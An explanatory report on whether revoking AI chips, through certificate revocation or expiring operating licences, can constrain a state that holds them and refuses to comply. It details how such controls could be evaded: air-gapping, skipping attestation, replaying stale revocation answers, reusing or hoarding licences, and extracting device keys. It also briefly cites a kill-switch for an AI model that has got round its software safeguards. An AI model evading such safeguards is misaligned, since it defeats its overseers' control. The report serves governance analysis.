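# Whether revocation can constrain AI chips held by a noncooperative state

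## What revoking a chip means, and why an isolated chip can ignore it

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic that AI models use, mainly multiplying large matrices. Companies and governments install thousands of them in data centres and link them with fast connections into clusters, so that many chips can work on one task. A leading AI developer may train its systems on more than 100,000 H100 chips from the American company NVIDIA, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

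Governments are interested in AI chips because they can withhold them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and send abroad. Chips are physical objects, and only a few firms, most of them in the United States and allied countries, can design or make the advanced ones. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but an export control works at the moment of sale. Once a chip is in a foreign data centre, whoever holds it decides what runs on it.

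Revocation is a way to keep some control over chips that others already hold. It can mean withdrawing a chip's permission to run, or telling others to stop trusting the chip's credentials. The authority that grants or withholds permission could be a government, a chipmaker or a group of states. Revocation is hardest to enforce against a state that has the chips in its own buildings and will not obey. Whether it affects such a state depends on what the chips need from the outside world.

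### Keys, attestations and revocation lists

Both forms of revocation depend on public-key signatures. A computer generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. Whoever holds the private key can sign messages, and anyone with the public key can check that a signature is genuine but cannot forge one.

A device key is a private key, unique to one chip, that the chip uses to prove its identity. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says the company fuses such a key into the silicon of its Blackwell chips during manufacture, where no software on the machine can read it. The authority signs permissions with its own secret key, called the signing key.

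An attestation is a statement about a chip's identity and software, signed with the device key. It helps a counterparty, meaning an outside party, decide whether to deal with the chip. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a standard from the internet standards body IETF, gives the example of a bank whose system might refuse to transact with a machine not known to be in a good state.

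The counterparty also needs a reason to believe that the device key belongs to a real chip. The manufacturer provides one by vouching for the key in a signed message called a certificate. If a thief later copies the key, for example, the manufacturer cannot recall every copy of the certificate, so it publishes a revocation list of certificates that nobody should trust any more. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) sets out the internet's standard for certificates and such lists. NVIDIA runs the modern equivalent, an online service that reports whether a chip's certificate is "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for one day, after which a careful counterparty asks again.

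A revocation list changes what outsiders believe about a chip. It has no connection to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

### What a chip depends on

Some chips need only electricity, cooling and software, all of which their owner can supply. An authority that wants to revoke such a chip has nothing to withdraw, although it can still refuse to sell the owner another. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that many data-centre chips already in circulation will keep working for years outside any scheme of hardware control, and that some of them predate attestation. It argues that control need only reach newly made chips, since the uncontrolled share of the world's computing power will shrink as new chips spread. That is reasonable for the world market, but it offers little against a state with a stockpile of old chips, where the authority has to wait for the hardware to wear out or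 become obsolete.

Other chips also run without anyone's permission, but their owners need a second party for some uses, such as a customer to rent the chip or a company that will load its confidential model only onto hardware it can verify. Revocation prevents those dealings, and the owner loses only their value.

A state that rents chips abroad is in an even weaker position, because the cloud provider holds the chips and can close the state's account. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty technical mechanisms for controlling AI hardware, Ansari (2026) rates this way of denying access as usable today, but adds that it cannot affect chips on the owner's own premises.

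Finally, a chip can be designed to run only while it has a valid operating licence, a signed digital message that lets one chip work for a limited time or a limited amount of computation. When the licence runs out, the chip halts or slows down until a new one arrives. Such schemes are usually called offline licensing because the chip needs no permanent network connection. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish these licences from export licences, which permit a sale. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, writes that a regulator could revoke a chip's use "simply by not re-issuing new licenses".

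For AI chips, this last kind of dependence still exists mostly as designs. NVIDIA says its chips contain no kill switch, and Ansari classes both built-in off-switches and remote disabling as still needing research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Intel sells something similar, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock extra functions of a processor they already own. But most of those customers, unlike a noncooperative state, want to stay on good terms with Intel.

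The same chip can depend on counterparties in one building and on nothing in another, because its dependencies come only partly from its hardware.

### One revoked chip in two data centres

Suppose NVIDIA revokes the certificate for the device key of a single chip in a commercial cloud. A company wants to rent the chip to run a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are a trade secret. The company keeps the model encrypted and will release the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. NVIDIA describes verifying a machine before sending it secrets as the normal order for confidential work.

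The chip produces its signed evidence, the verifying software queries the status service, and the service returns "revoked", so the check fails. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that a user who encounters this failure stop using the device and obtain a replacement. The company withholds its decryption key, so the model never reaches the chip. The cloud provider cannot rent the machine to any customer who checks, and it will probably replace the chip.

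Even in the cloud, a customer who never asks for an attestation won't notice that a chip has been revoked. A job that was already running may well continue, because the check typically happens only once, at startup.

A state can run the same chip in an isolated data centre, with no connection to the authority or to any counterparty. The state owns the building, the power supply, the model and the data, so it doesn't need attestation to protect its secrets from the operator, and its engineers can skip it. No query then goes to the status service, and the chip runs at the same speed after the revocation as before. The remedy in NVIDIA's guide depends on the user choosing to follow it, and the guide lists no step by which a failed check halts the device.

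The state might want attestation for its own purposes, such as catching tampered machines, but this would not necessarily give the authority leverage over it. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes an on-site system that stores revocation data locally and suits air-gapped sites, which have no link to outside networks. Access requires an agreement with NVIDIA, which the company could presumably end. But a state that runs its own checks decides how old the revocation data can be, so it can keep using the last list issued before its chips were revoked.

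After revocation, the state can no longer prove to outsiders that the chip is genuine. This matters only if the state needs to prove it to someone.

### Why silence has to stop the chip

A command to switch the chip off has to reach it over a cable or an antenna, and the holder of the chip controls both. The holder can unplug the cable, line the room with metal to block radio signals, and move the chip to a building the authority doesn't know about. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, concludes that there is no reliable way to get an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places.

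Designers can get around this by making the chip stop unless it receives a message, much as a dead man's switch brakes a train when the driver lets go. In Petrie's design, circuits inside the chip keep a usage allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on. A valid licence raises the allowance, and each operation lowers it. While the allowance is at zero, the circuits block logic the chip needs to work. A state that isolates such a chip also cuts off its supply of licences.

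Some internet certificates also rely on expiry instead of revocation. Under the IETF's *No Revocation Available for X.509 Public Key Certificates*, issuers publish no revocation information for very short-lived certificates, because each one expires before anyone could detect a problem, report it and notify others.

A chip with a dead man's switch can work offline in an air-gapped building, but the state holding it still needs the authority's consent and somebody to carry the licences in. In the scheme Petrie proposed in 2024, the owner of air-gapped chips could collect their identification numbers and email them to the regulator.

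Revocation by withholding new licences takes effect only when the chip's last licence runs out, which may be well after the authority has made its decision. The example licence in the 2024 scheme covers 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At one to two billion cycles a second, that is roughly six to twelve days of continuous running, and a state that has saved up unused licences gets longer. Shorter licences would reduce the delay, but they would also make honest owners more likely to lose the use of their chips when a network or licensing office fails. Petrie suggests periods of days for this reason.

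A dead man's switch also has to be in place before a dispute starts. A software update could in principle add one to chips already sold, but somebody has to install it, and a state that expects to defy the authority has a strong reason not to. Once the switch is in place, blocking messages won't keep the chip running. The state has to unlock the chip, which means making it run without a valid operating licence, by defeating the circuit that does the counting.

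### Which states the question concerns

How good the lock must be depends on who is attacking it. The usual classification comes from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, and O'Gara and colleagues adopt it with these definitions:

- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. A company that would cut a corner if nobody was looking fits here.
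- In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. A government that has signed an agreement and means to cheat on it is an example.
- In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out.

A noncooperative state is one that physically holds the chips and will not obey the authority, whether openly or secretly, so the question concerns both the covert and the open settings. One state may pass through all three settings by buying chips as an ordinary customer, cheating secretly for a while, and then publicly breaking with the authority. It would still have the chips it bought at the beginning, with whatever protection they had then.

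Open defiance helps the authority in one respect, because a state that announces it can expect no more licences after that day, whereas a covert cheat may keep receiving them for months. But open defiance is the hardest case for the lock itself, because it removes every safeguard that relies on fear of discovery. Ansari argues that such hardware should be tamper-evident, so that inspectors can see whether someone has interfered with a chip, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs of diversion. That standard seems right for a covert cheat, but a broken seal reveals nothing new about a state that has already expelled the inspectors. Such a state can openly put its national laboratories to work on the chips, ruining hundreds while it learns how to open the rest.

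Chip security usually protects the user from outsiders, but with revocation, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, the user may be the attacker. CNAS warns that commercial versions of the technology typically do not defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Even Petrie's 2025 design, which would scatter thousands of separate locks across each chip, is meant mainly to stop a secret non-state project with about a billion dollars. Petrie classes a state unlocking chips openly as the "ambitious" threat model.

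Advocates of operating licences think that an expiring permission can bind even a noncooperative state if the lock is good enough. Others look to the counterparties the state must deal with. Sceptics reply that whoever holds the chips ultimately controls them, and some would settle for delay. These groups disagree about whether a state could unlock its chips, what past cases of other equipment being cut off from abroad imply, and how much residual capability (what the state can still do with AI after its revocable chips stop) would remain. They also disagree about whether any state would knowingly buy such chips, and whether disabling them would be unlawful or would escalate a crisis.

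## The case that expiring operating licences can bind a state

If a state holds chips that halt when their operating licences expire, the authority that issues the licences can enforce its decision by withholding new ones. Most sanctions instead require the side imposing them to act, by stopping a shipment, freezing an account or, in an extreme case, bombing a building, and the target can try to evade the action. Cutting the chips off from outside contact does not help the state avoid expiry, because it also blocks new licences.

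Licences would also make it harder for a state to keep cheating in secret. Under an export control, a smuggler has to deceive the seller only once. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, put them in a data centre there for inspectors to see, and later sent them on to China. Had those chips needed weekly licences, the shell company would have had to keep applying for them after the data centre was empty. It could have done this for a while, since a licence is a small file that the company could forward to China. But once somebody discovered the fraud, the authority could have disabled the chips by refusing to renew their licences, whereas under present controls an investigator would learn only where the chips used to be.

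The scale of AI work also helps the authority. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, so a state gains little by unlocking a handful in a laboratory. It needs a method it can easily repeat across its whole stock.

How soon a state would feel the loss of its licences depends on what a licence contains and how the chip keeps count.

### A licence that existing chips could check

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed scheme for chips like today's. The chipmaker would add licensing to the firmware, the built-in software that a chip loads when it starts. The scheme needs no new silicon because it uses security features that many chips already have. Petrie infers that NVIDIA's H100 has the essential features because its product brief describes signature checks on firmware and protection against reinstalling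 old versions. The scheme also needs some spare secure memory, and the brief does not specify how much the H100 has.

A licence is a file containing the number of clock cycles it allows, the identity number of the one chip it is for, and its own serial number. The regulator signs the file with the signing key. A clock cycle is one tick of the internal clock that paces a chip's circuits. O'Gara and colleagues list energy, multiplications and memory traffic among the other things designers could meter. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow running time, which is simple to regulate. Most chips also have several clocks, so comparing them may expose tampering. Slowing the main clock would not help the holder much, because the licence would last longer but cover no more cycles of work.

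When the chip starts up, it goes through these steps:

1. It checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. Firmware that somebody has altered fails this check and does not load.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence and tests it. The identity number must match the chip, the serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before, and the allowance must make sense (a negative number fails). The signature must also match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
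3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does no computation until a valid one arrives.
4. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records its serial number and adds the allowance to a usage meter.
5. The chip then works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and goes back to the second step.

Owners could load several licences in advance, so the chip moves from one to the next with hardly a pause. Switching the power off erases whatever remains of the current licence. To preserve it, the chip would need memory that it could rewrite but its owner could not, which is hard to provide.

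An owner might try to avoid the licensing requirement by reinstalling older firmware that the manufacturer signed but that contains no licensing code. Rollback protection prevents this. The chip stores a number that can only increase, and it won't load any firmware version below that number. For this to work, either the manufacturer must set the number at the factory or the owner must raise it when installing the update.

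But the ratchet blocks only versions older than its current setting. If the manufacturer ever releases flawed firmware, a state that has installed it can stop updating and exploit the flaw for as long as the chips last. Licensing is a partial remedy, because owners must keep renewing their licences and the authority can require them to install fixes first. CNAS counts this among licensing's benefits. It works on a customer, but a state that plans to defy the authority can wait until its engineers find a flaw, keep it secret, and then break off relations.

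The other easy trick is to reuse a licence. If the chip stores the last serial number in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory, load a licence, use it up and then restore the copy, which contains no trace of the licence. Signing the stored record would not help, because the restored copy would also have a genuine signature. Petrie therefore proposes to record used licences in the same kind of memory as the ratchet, which consists of microscopic fuses that the chip can burn out but never repair. However, an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare.

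### How long the chips would keep running

Petrie's example licence of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles lasts 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a data-centre AI chip. Five years of continuous running would use up 268 such licences. If each licence burns one fuse and the chip has 100 to spare, it can accept no new licences after about 22 months. For 100 fuses to last five years, each licence has to cover about 18 days, or two months if the chip has only 30 fuses. Each restart also wastes part of a licence and burns another fuse.

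Fuses therefore push the authority towards longer licences, and longer licences make any hoard more valuable:

| Length of each licence | Licences used in five years of continuous running | Running time from ten saved licences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 1,826 | 10 days |
| 6.8 days | 268 | 68 days |
| 18 days | 100 | about 6 months |
| 61 days | 30 | about 20 months |

A licence that counts cycles limits how long a chip can run but has no expiry date, so a state with ten saved licences could switch its chips off and turn them back on months later for a job it cared about. CNAS describes time-based licences as an alternative. These would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not set back or stop.

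A state can hoard licences only if it receives more than it uses. If the authority issues exactly enough for continuous running, the state can save one 6.8-day licence only by leaving the chip idle for 6.8 days, which delays computing without adding any. In practice, an authority would probably issue some licences early so that honest owners never ran out, and a state could hoard this surplus without idling its chips. Petrie proposes making owners prove, through attestation, that their chips have used the old licences before they get more. The hoard can then be no larger than the reserve the authority has chosen to allow.

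Petrie also sketches a variant for chips without enough secure memory. Each time the chip starts, it creates a request containing fresh random data. The owner sends the request to the regulator, who signs it and sends it back. Because the signed reply is valid only for that request, the owner cannot save it for a later restart. The drawback is that every restart requires an exchange with the regulator.

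### Thousands of locks in one chip

The firmware scheme gives each chip one main lock, and Petrie concedes that it is open to physical attack, though perhaps not cheaply across thousands of chips. Petrie's later design, published in 2025, keeps the fresh request but builds it into the silicon thousands of times, in small circuits called security blocks that each require their own licence.

A block first generates a random 128-bit number. The chip sends the number through its owner to the authority, which signs a licence for that number alone and sends it back. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance. If a block happened to repeat a number that already had a licence, somebody could reuse the old licence. Petrie calculates the odds of this at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, even after 36 trillion earlier licences, enough for 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, renewed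 twice a day for five years.

The allowance returns to zero when a chip loses power. This largely removes the problem of stockpiling, because a licence saved from last month will not match the number a block generates today. A state could still try to build up a large allowance on its running chips before breaking with the authority, but the authority would have to sign every addition and could set a cap. The state would then have to keep every chip powered without interruption to preserve its allowance.

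In Petrie's simplest example, the essential logic that a block controls is a switch on a data path. The switch sends a packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. When the allowance reaches zero, the switch stops working and the chip produces wrong results. The designers would have to check the chip's layout to make sure that no useful path avoids the blocks.

In most computer security, the defender has to stop every attack because a single success is enough for the attacker. Petrie argues that spreading locks across a chip reverses this, since someone who defeats one lock still has a useless chip. To get a working one, the attacker must disable most of the locks without damaging the logic beside them, then repeat this on thousands more chips.

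The blocks would take up little space. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator can use as few as 70 transistors, so Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. But Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout, and that faulty ones could stop a chip whose owner has a valid licence.

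#### Why the lock contains no secret

A simpler lock might use a password, or a secret key that the chip shares with the authority. The chip would need its own copy to check licences, and anyone who read that copy out of the silicon could write new licences. A state that had the chip and good microscopes would be in a good position to try this.

Public-key signatures avoid this because the block needs only the public key, which Petrie's design puts into its wiring. A laboratory that takes the chip apart will find the public key, but that key doesn't need to be secret. The signing key never leaves the authority, so an attacker has to change the circuit, steal the signing key or break the signature scheme.

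A state might conceivably manage the last of these, since it may know of unpublished weaknesses. Quantum computers could also defeat the signature schemes in common use. Petrie suggests mixing different kinds of block on the same chip, including one that uses no cryptography. For this kind, the manufacturer stores 10,000 secret random bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. The block picks 50 positions at random, and a valid licence must contain the bits at those positions.

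Each licence reveals 50 secret bits to the holder, so 100 licences over five years reveal at most 5,000, or half of the total. A holder trying to forge the next licence would then know about 25 of its 50 bits and have to guess the rest, which leaves about 34 million combinations. If the block waits one second after each attempt, trying them all takes about a year.

These blocks contain a secret, so they lack the advantage of public keys. They also need longer licences, about a month each, so that the supply of secret bits lasts. A cut-off would still take less than a month, because the chip also needs the blocks with shorter licences, which would stop first.

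#### Which adversary the design is for

Petrie's main adversary is the covert billion-dollar project, which has expert knowledge of hardware, and the aim is to prevent it from using 10,000 or more chips without permission. In the "ambitious" case, the adversary is an openly defiant state, which Petrie says might have advantages the covert project lacks: a role in designing or making the chips, secret knowledge of cryptographic flaws, and existing tools for sophisticated physical attacks. Petrie's confidence in the design applies most clearly to the covert project. The extra kinds of block are a precaution against the defiant state's abilities, which outsiders cannot measure.

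Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered money for prototypes of licensing schemes, including Petrie's, but the funder thought openly hostile states would probably succeed in tampering with any such mechanism. It considered them more promising against adversaries who cheat but fear discovery, because a reasonable chance of getting caught may deter them.

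Chips stop working when their licences expire, whether or not the state fears discovery, provided the state cannot defeat the lock that enforces expiry.

### How long a licence should last

If chips hold only a small reserve of licences, a cut-off takes effect quickly, but a lost connection could also stop an honest owner's chips. Petrie would therefore issue enough licences for several days, giving engineers time to restore the connection, set up a satellite link or carry licences in on a storage device.

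A chip could top up its allowance twice a day and still always hold a three-day reserve, which would let a state keep computing for three days after revocation. This delay depends on the size of the reserve when the authority stops issuing licences, and hardly at all on how often the chip renews. O'Gara and colleagues leave theAI chip's right allowance per licence as an open research question.

Each licence states its own allowance, so the authority could vary the reserves, giving a close ally several weeks and a doubtful customer two days. It could also shorten a state's licences as relations worsened, though the state would notice and might end cooperation early, while it still held longer licences. On existing chips, the shortage of fuses would limit how short the authority could make licences.

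A milder penalty would also reduce the harm from accidents. In a scheme from the research organisation RAND, which Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence slows to 1% of its normal performance instead of halting. A hospital or a bank could keep small workloads running while it sorted out its licences. A defiant state with 100,000 unlicensed chips would have roughly the computing power of 1,000 licensed ones.

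Renewal in the 2025 design poses a security problem for owners of air-gapped chips, because it requires sending out a random number from every block. Petrie estimates this at about 10 kilobytes per chip, but 10,000 blocks at 128 bits each would need 160 kilobytes, or 16 gigabytes per renewal for a cluster of 100,000 chips. Because encrypted data also looks random, a security officer at a military data centre would have trouble proving that those gigabytes contained no stolen secrets, and might well prefer longer licences so that data leaves the site less often.

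These choices also affect how much power the authority has. CNAS says that licensing does not imply an ability to shut chips down at will, and its working paper does not advocate one. Licensing differs from that ability because the authority cannot take back a licence it has issued, and the holder can work out how long its chips will run. The scheme is still very close to an off-switch if the holder's reserve is one day, whereas a reserve of two months gives the holder time to negotiate.

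The authority can enforce its decision by issuing no new licences, but it still has to protect the signing key. A thief who copied the key could issue unlimited licences, and the authority could not replace the matching public key in the wiring of chips already made. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can sign. Losing the key would be as bad as having it stolen, since every chip that depended on it would stop permanently. The authority would therefore keep backups in several places, and would have to protect each one from thieves.

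### Chips already sold

The 2025 design can apply only to chips not yet made, because nobody can add security blocks to finished silicon. The firmware scheme could also apply to chips already in use, but only if their owners install the update.

Petrie suggests that governments compel the update where they have the power to. Elsewhere, the update could be a condition of the manufacturer's warranty or of favourable treatment by the United States on a customer's next export licence application. Owners would prove through attestation that they had installed the new firmware and raised the ratchet, so that they could not quietly return to the old version.

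These incentives would work on a company that hopes to buy more chips and on a state that still wants to trade, as many states may before a crisis. A state that expects a break in relations and refuses the update would lose its warranty and perhaps its place in the queue for new chips, but the authority could have imposed both penalties without a licensing scheme.

The authority's reach would therefore grow mainly through new sales, at a pace that depends on how fast old chips' share of computing power shrinks. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of NVIDIA chips doubles every ten months. If that rate continued and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would provide about 4% of the total after four years. But if a state bought heavily before the locks arrived and little afterwards, most of its computing power would remain unlocked, even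 if that was a small share of the world's total.

A state could also accept the update to keep buying chips, and then have both locked and unlocked chips when it broke with the authority. The authority's leverage would come only from the locked chips.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Petrie estimated that a rough proof of concept for the firmware scheme might take three months and a sturdier version six, and that deployment could follow within a year. Petrie thought the job simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because those limits had to distinguish mining from other work, whereas a licence only turns the chip on or off. The regulator could keep the same licence format and approval process when better hardware arrived, so the early version would also give the institutions practice.

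The usual estimate for properly hardened chips, from a January 2024 CNAS report, is that leading firms would need 18 months to four years, mostly to make the chips resist tampering. CNAS envisaged firmware licences first, then chips that show evidence of tampering, and finally chips that withstand it. Ansari repeats the estimate and adds four years for the chips to spread widely enough to matter, which makes five and a half to eight years in total. If serious work began in January 2027, wide coverage would come between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

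Both figures are judgments made before anyone had built the licensing mechanism. Petrie wrote more than two years ago that deploying the first stage might take one year, so that stage is already behind the most hopeful schedule. The delay is weak evidence about the engineering, since no government has required licences and chipmakers have had little reason to build them. But it does suggest that such technical estimates are poor guides to when a state might face these chips.

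The closest thing to a prototype from 2026 seems to be a Princeton senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). Forzani designed a small circuit that disables or slows a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work, and tested it in chip-design code on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit correctly recognised genuine commands and rejected replayed ones. It took about 1,376 clock cycles to authenticate each command, which is under a millionth of a second at 1.7 billion cycles a second, and would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

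Forzani's circuit supports the claim that checking a command and halting a processor takes very little silicon. It does not test Petrie's idea, because it waits for a command to switch off, and a state that held the chip could keep any command from reaching it. The circuit is meant to stop an AI model that has got round its software safeguards, in a data centre whose operator wants the switch to work. It also relies on a secret key stored on the chip, which Petrie's main design avoids.

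A more ambitious idea, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would put a secure processor beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could enforce many kinds of rule, including operating licences. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an early prototype worked in a demonstration in November 2024, and the project received about $4 million in funding that month. But when that essay appeared, the technology was not ready for use and nobody was actively developing it.

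On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI hardware to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking the identity and location of chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and customers can use it to satisfy audits by the US Commerce Department. NVIDIA announced no operating licences alongside it. If a chip stops reporting, the company and the auditors may learn that something is wrong, but the announcement describes nothing that would make the chip stop working.

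## The case for revoking through the parties a chip must deal with

Operating licences work only if the state cannot defeat a lock inside the chip. The second design leaves the chip running, but the authority tells everyone else to stop trusting it, so the state loses whatever it needed from them.

The main advantage is that the refusal happens outside the state's territory. Engineers who take a chip apart may learn how to make it run, but they cannot make a foreign company send its model to that chip. The design also builds on NVIDIA's existing device keys and certificate status service. Mistaken revocations do less harm too, because a hospital whose chips lose their certificates by accident can keep using them while the manufacturer corrects the error.

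Revocation penalizes a state only as much as the state needs the parties that refuse to deal with its chips. A Starlink terminal is an extreme case of dependence because it is useless without satellites that SpaceX controls, whereas an AI chip can compute without any outside party.

### One attestation check, step by step

Before a company sends a confidential model to a rented NVIDIA chip, its software checks the chip, in steps that largely follow a developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*:

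1. The software generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine with a request for a report.
2. The chip takes fingerprints of its driver and firmware, puts them in a report with the nonce, and signs the report with its device key.
3. The software obtains the chip's certificate and follows the chain of signatures from it up to NVIDIA.
4. It asks NVIDIA's status service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
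5. It checks the report's signature against the public key in the chip's certificate. It also looks for the nonce from the first step, because an old report would contain a different one.
6. It compares the fingerprints with official values that NVIDIA signs and publishes, the "golden" measurements of NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*.
7. It accepts or rejects the chip.

Revocation can take effect at the fourth step, which concerns one chip, or at the sixth, which concerns a software version. When NVIDIA revokes a driver or firmware version, it tells users to switch to another. An authority could therefore make a whole country's chips fail the check by revoking an old version and withholding the new one. But a driver is a file, so a state could probably get a copy from a customer who has it.

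The counterparty decides which results of a revocation check matter. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists these results, which include a certificate's status, its expiry date and the reason for any revocation. NVIDIA's software has a setting for accepting certificates that are on hold, according to package notes reproduced by Socket, a software security company. An authority that revokes a chip therefore relies on counterparties to honor the revocation, unless it can compel them to.

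#### Old answers and missing answers

The status service's answer can be out of date. A counterparty that saved a "good" answer before a revocation may still rely on it afterward. The state can also cause this deliberately if the customer's software runs on the state's machine. The software's status query then travels over the state's network, where the state can intercept it and return an earlier "good" answer. A second nonce, sent with the query, would let the software detect the old answer, but NVIDIA makes this nonce optional and omits it from its sample command. Without the nonce, the old answer works until it expires.

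A customer checking a chip's revocation status sometimes gets no answer. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, even a customer that does the comparison on its own machine needs NVIDIA's online services for the official values and the revocation status. Intel runs a separate attestation service that passes evidence from NVIDIA chips to NVIDIA, and it issues no approval if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. This is the safe choice, but an outage at NVIDIA can then shut out honest owners. If a customer instead accepts chips without an answer, a state could get revoked chips accepted by blocking the query.

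A customer who skips the check will not notice a revocation, and the state could fool a customer who does check by answering with the device key of another chip that has not been revoked. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that a state could similarly extract a chip's key and use it to fake the chip's location.

### Who can refuse a chip, and what the state loses

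A state that rents out revoked chips loses revenue from cloud customers who check whether a chip has been revoked. These will mostly be companies with secrets to protect. A customer who processes public data has little reason to care, and may welcome a discount. Governments could require their own companies to check, but the state could still look for customers elsewhere. Ansari describes the same weakness in controls on cloud providers, where a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several others.

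Owners of model weights can do more damage than customers can, because a state can replace a customer more easily than a leading model. If a developer releases its weights only to chips that pass attestation, a revoked chip will not receive the next version. The state can still train its own model or use one with public weights, but it loses the difference in quality. The terms of release determine what happens to a model it has already received. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest that a leading country might give a rival irrevocable access to a model on the rival's own chips, to reassure the rival that it won't be left behind. A developer that agrees to this cannot withdraw the model later.

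Cutting a revoked chip off from the other chips in its cluster would do more damage than cutting it off from any other party, because a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data. But with today's chips, the owner decides which ones to connect, so a state can link its revoked chips to one another and to its unrevoked ones, and skip any check between them.

The manufacturer's update service supplies bug fixes and support for new software. A state can write some software itself, but it can't replace firmware that must carry the manufacturer's signature. It can still use the last version it has, and the flaws in that version will matter less in an isolated data centre, where outsiders have trouble reaching them, than in a commercial cloud.

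Partners in an international agreement hold back from dangerous AI work on the understanding that the state does too. Attestation helps the state prove that it is keeping its side. If the partners stop trusting its chips' attestations, they may end their own restraint, refuse to sell it more chips or impose sanctions. The state may find other trading partners, but it can't replace a rival's restraint with anything it produces at home. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, acknowledge that such pressure works least well on those most likely to misuse AI.

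### A state with foreign customers and a state with none

A state might own 50,000 chips and rent 40,000 of them to foreign companies. If the authority revokes all its chips, and the customers using 30,000 of the rented ones run the check and leave, the state loses three-quarters of its rental business and much of the return on its data centres. A government that depends on this income has a good reason to avoid revocation in the first place.

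If the state defies the authority anyway, though, it now has 30,000 idle chips to add to the 10,000 it already had for its own projects. The revocation has punished the state, but it has also quadrupled the computing power available for the projects the authority objected to. Refusal by customers is therefore more useful as a threat than as a way to stop a particular AI project.

A state may own its chips, train its own models, run its own network and serve only its own citizens and agencies. Such a state has no foreign customers to lose and doesn't need anyone else's model weights. Its chips will gradually fall behind on updates, and its partners may retaliate, but neither stops a training run already under way. To stop the run through a counterparty, the authority would need one inside the state's own data centre, where the only candidates are the other chips.

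### Chips that check one another

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would make every chip a party that the chips around it must deal with. David "davidad" Dalrymple devised the concept, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues gave the first detailed account in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). A shorter memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), says the aim is for every major power to be confident that no other has the technical means to break the agreed rules alone.

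Each AI chip's sealed enclosure would contain a secure processor, called the guarantee processor, that handles all data going in or out. It could read, encrypt, sign or block that data. If sensors detected someone breaking into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. It could also burn out fuses across the AI chip to disable the chip permanently.

For example, the chips could enforce a limit on the size of training runs on one another. Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to its chip's results, recording how much computation went into them. The next processor adds its own chip's work to the total and passes the receipt on. If combining two results would push the total over the limit, the processor blocks the operation. A state could not evade the limit by splitting the work among many chips, because the receipts travel with the results.

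#### How a cluster could exclude a revoked chip

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how such chips would form a cluster. The operator declares which chips will send data to which. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips on its list and creates a session key, a temporary secret for encrypting its output. It sends the session key to each approved recipient, encrypted so that only that recipient can read it. A revoked chip gets no session key, so it can't decrypt the data it receives.

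They estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take work equal to about 3% of the chip's computing power, and that encrypting all the traffic on its slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%.

The effect of revocation on an isolated state depends on where the processors look up the public keys. In one version, an outside governance system must approve each cluster. A state that cuts the connection cannot form new clusters, much as if its operating licences had run out. In the other version, each processor stores a table of keys locally. This suits air-gapped sites, but an isolated state can keep using a table from before the revocation, and its chips will still accept one another.

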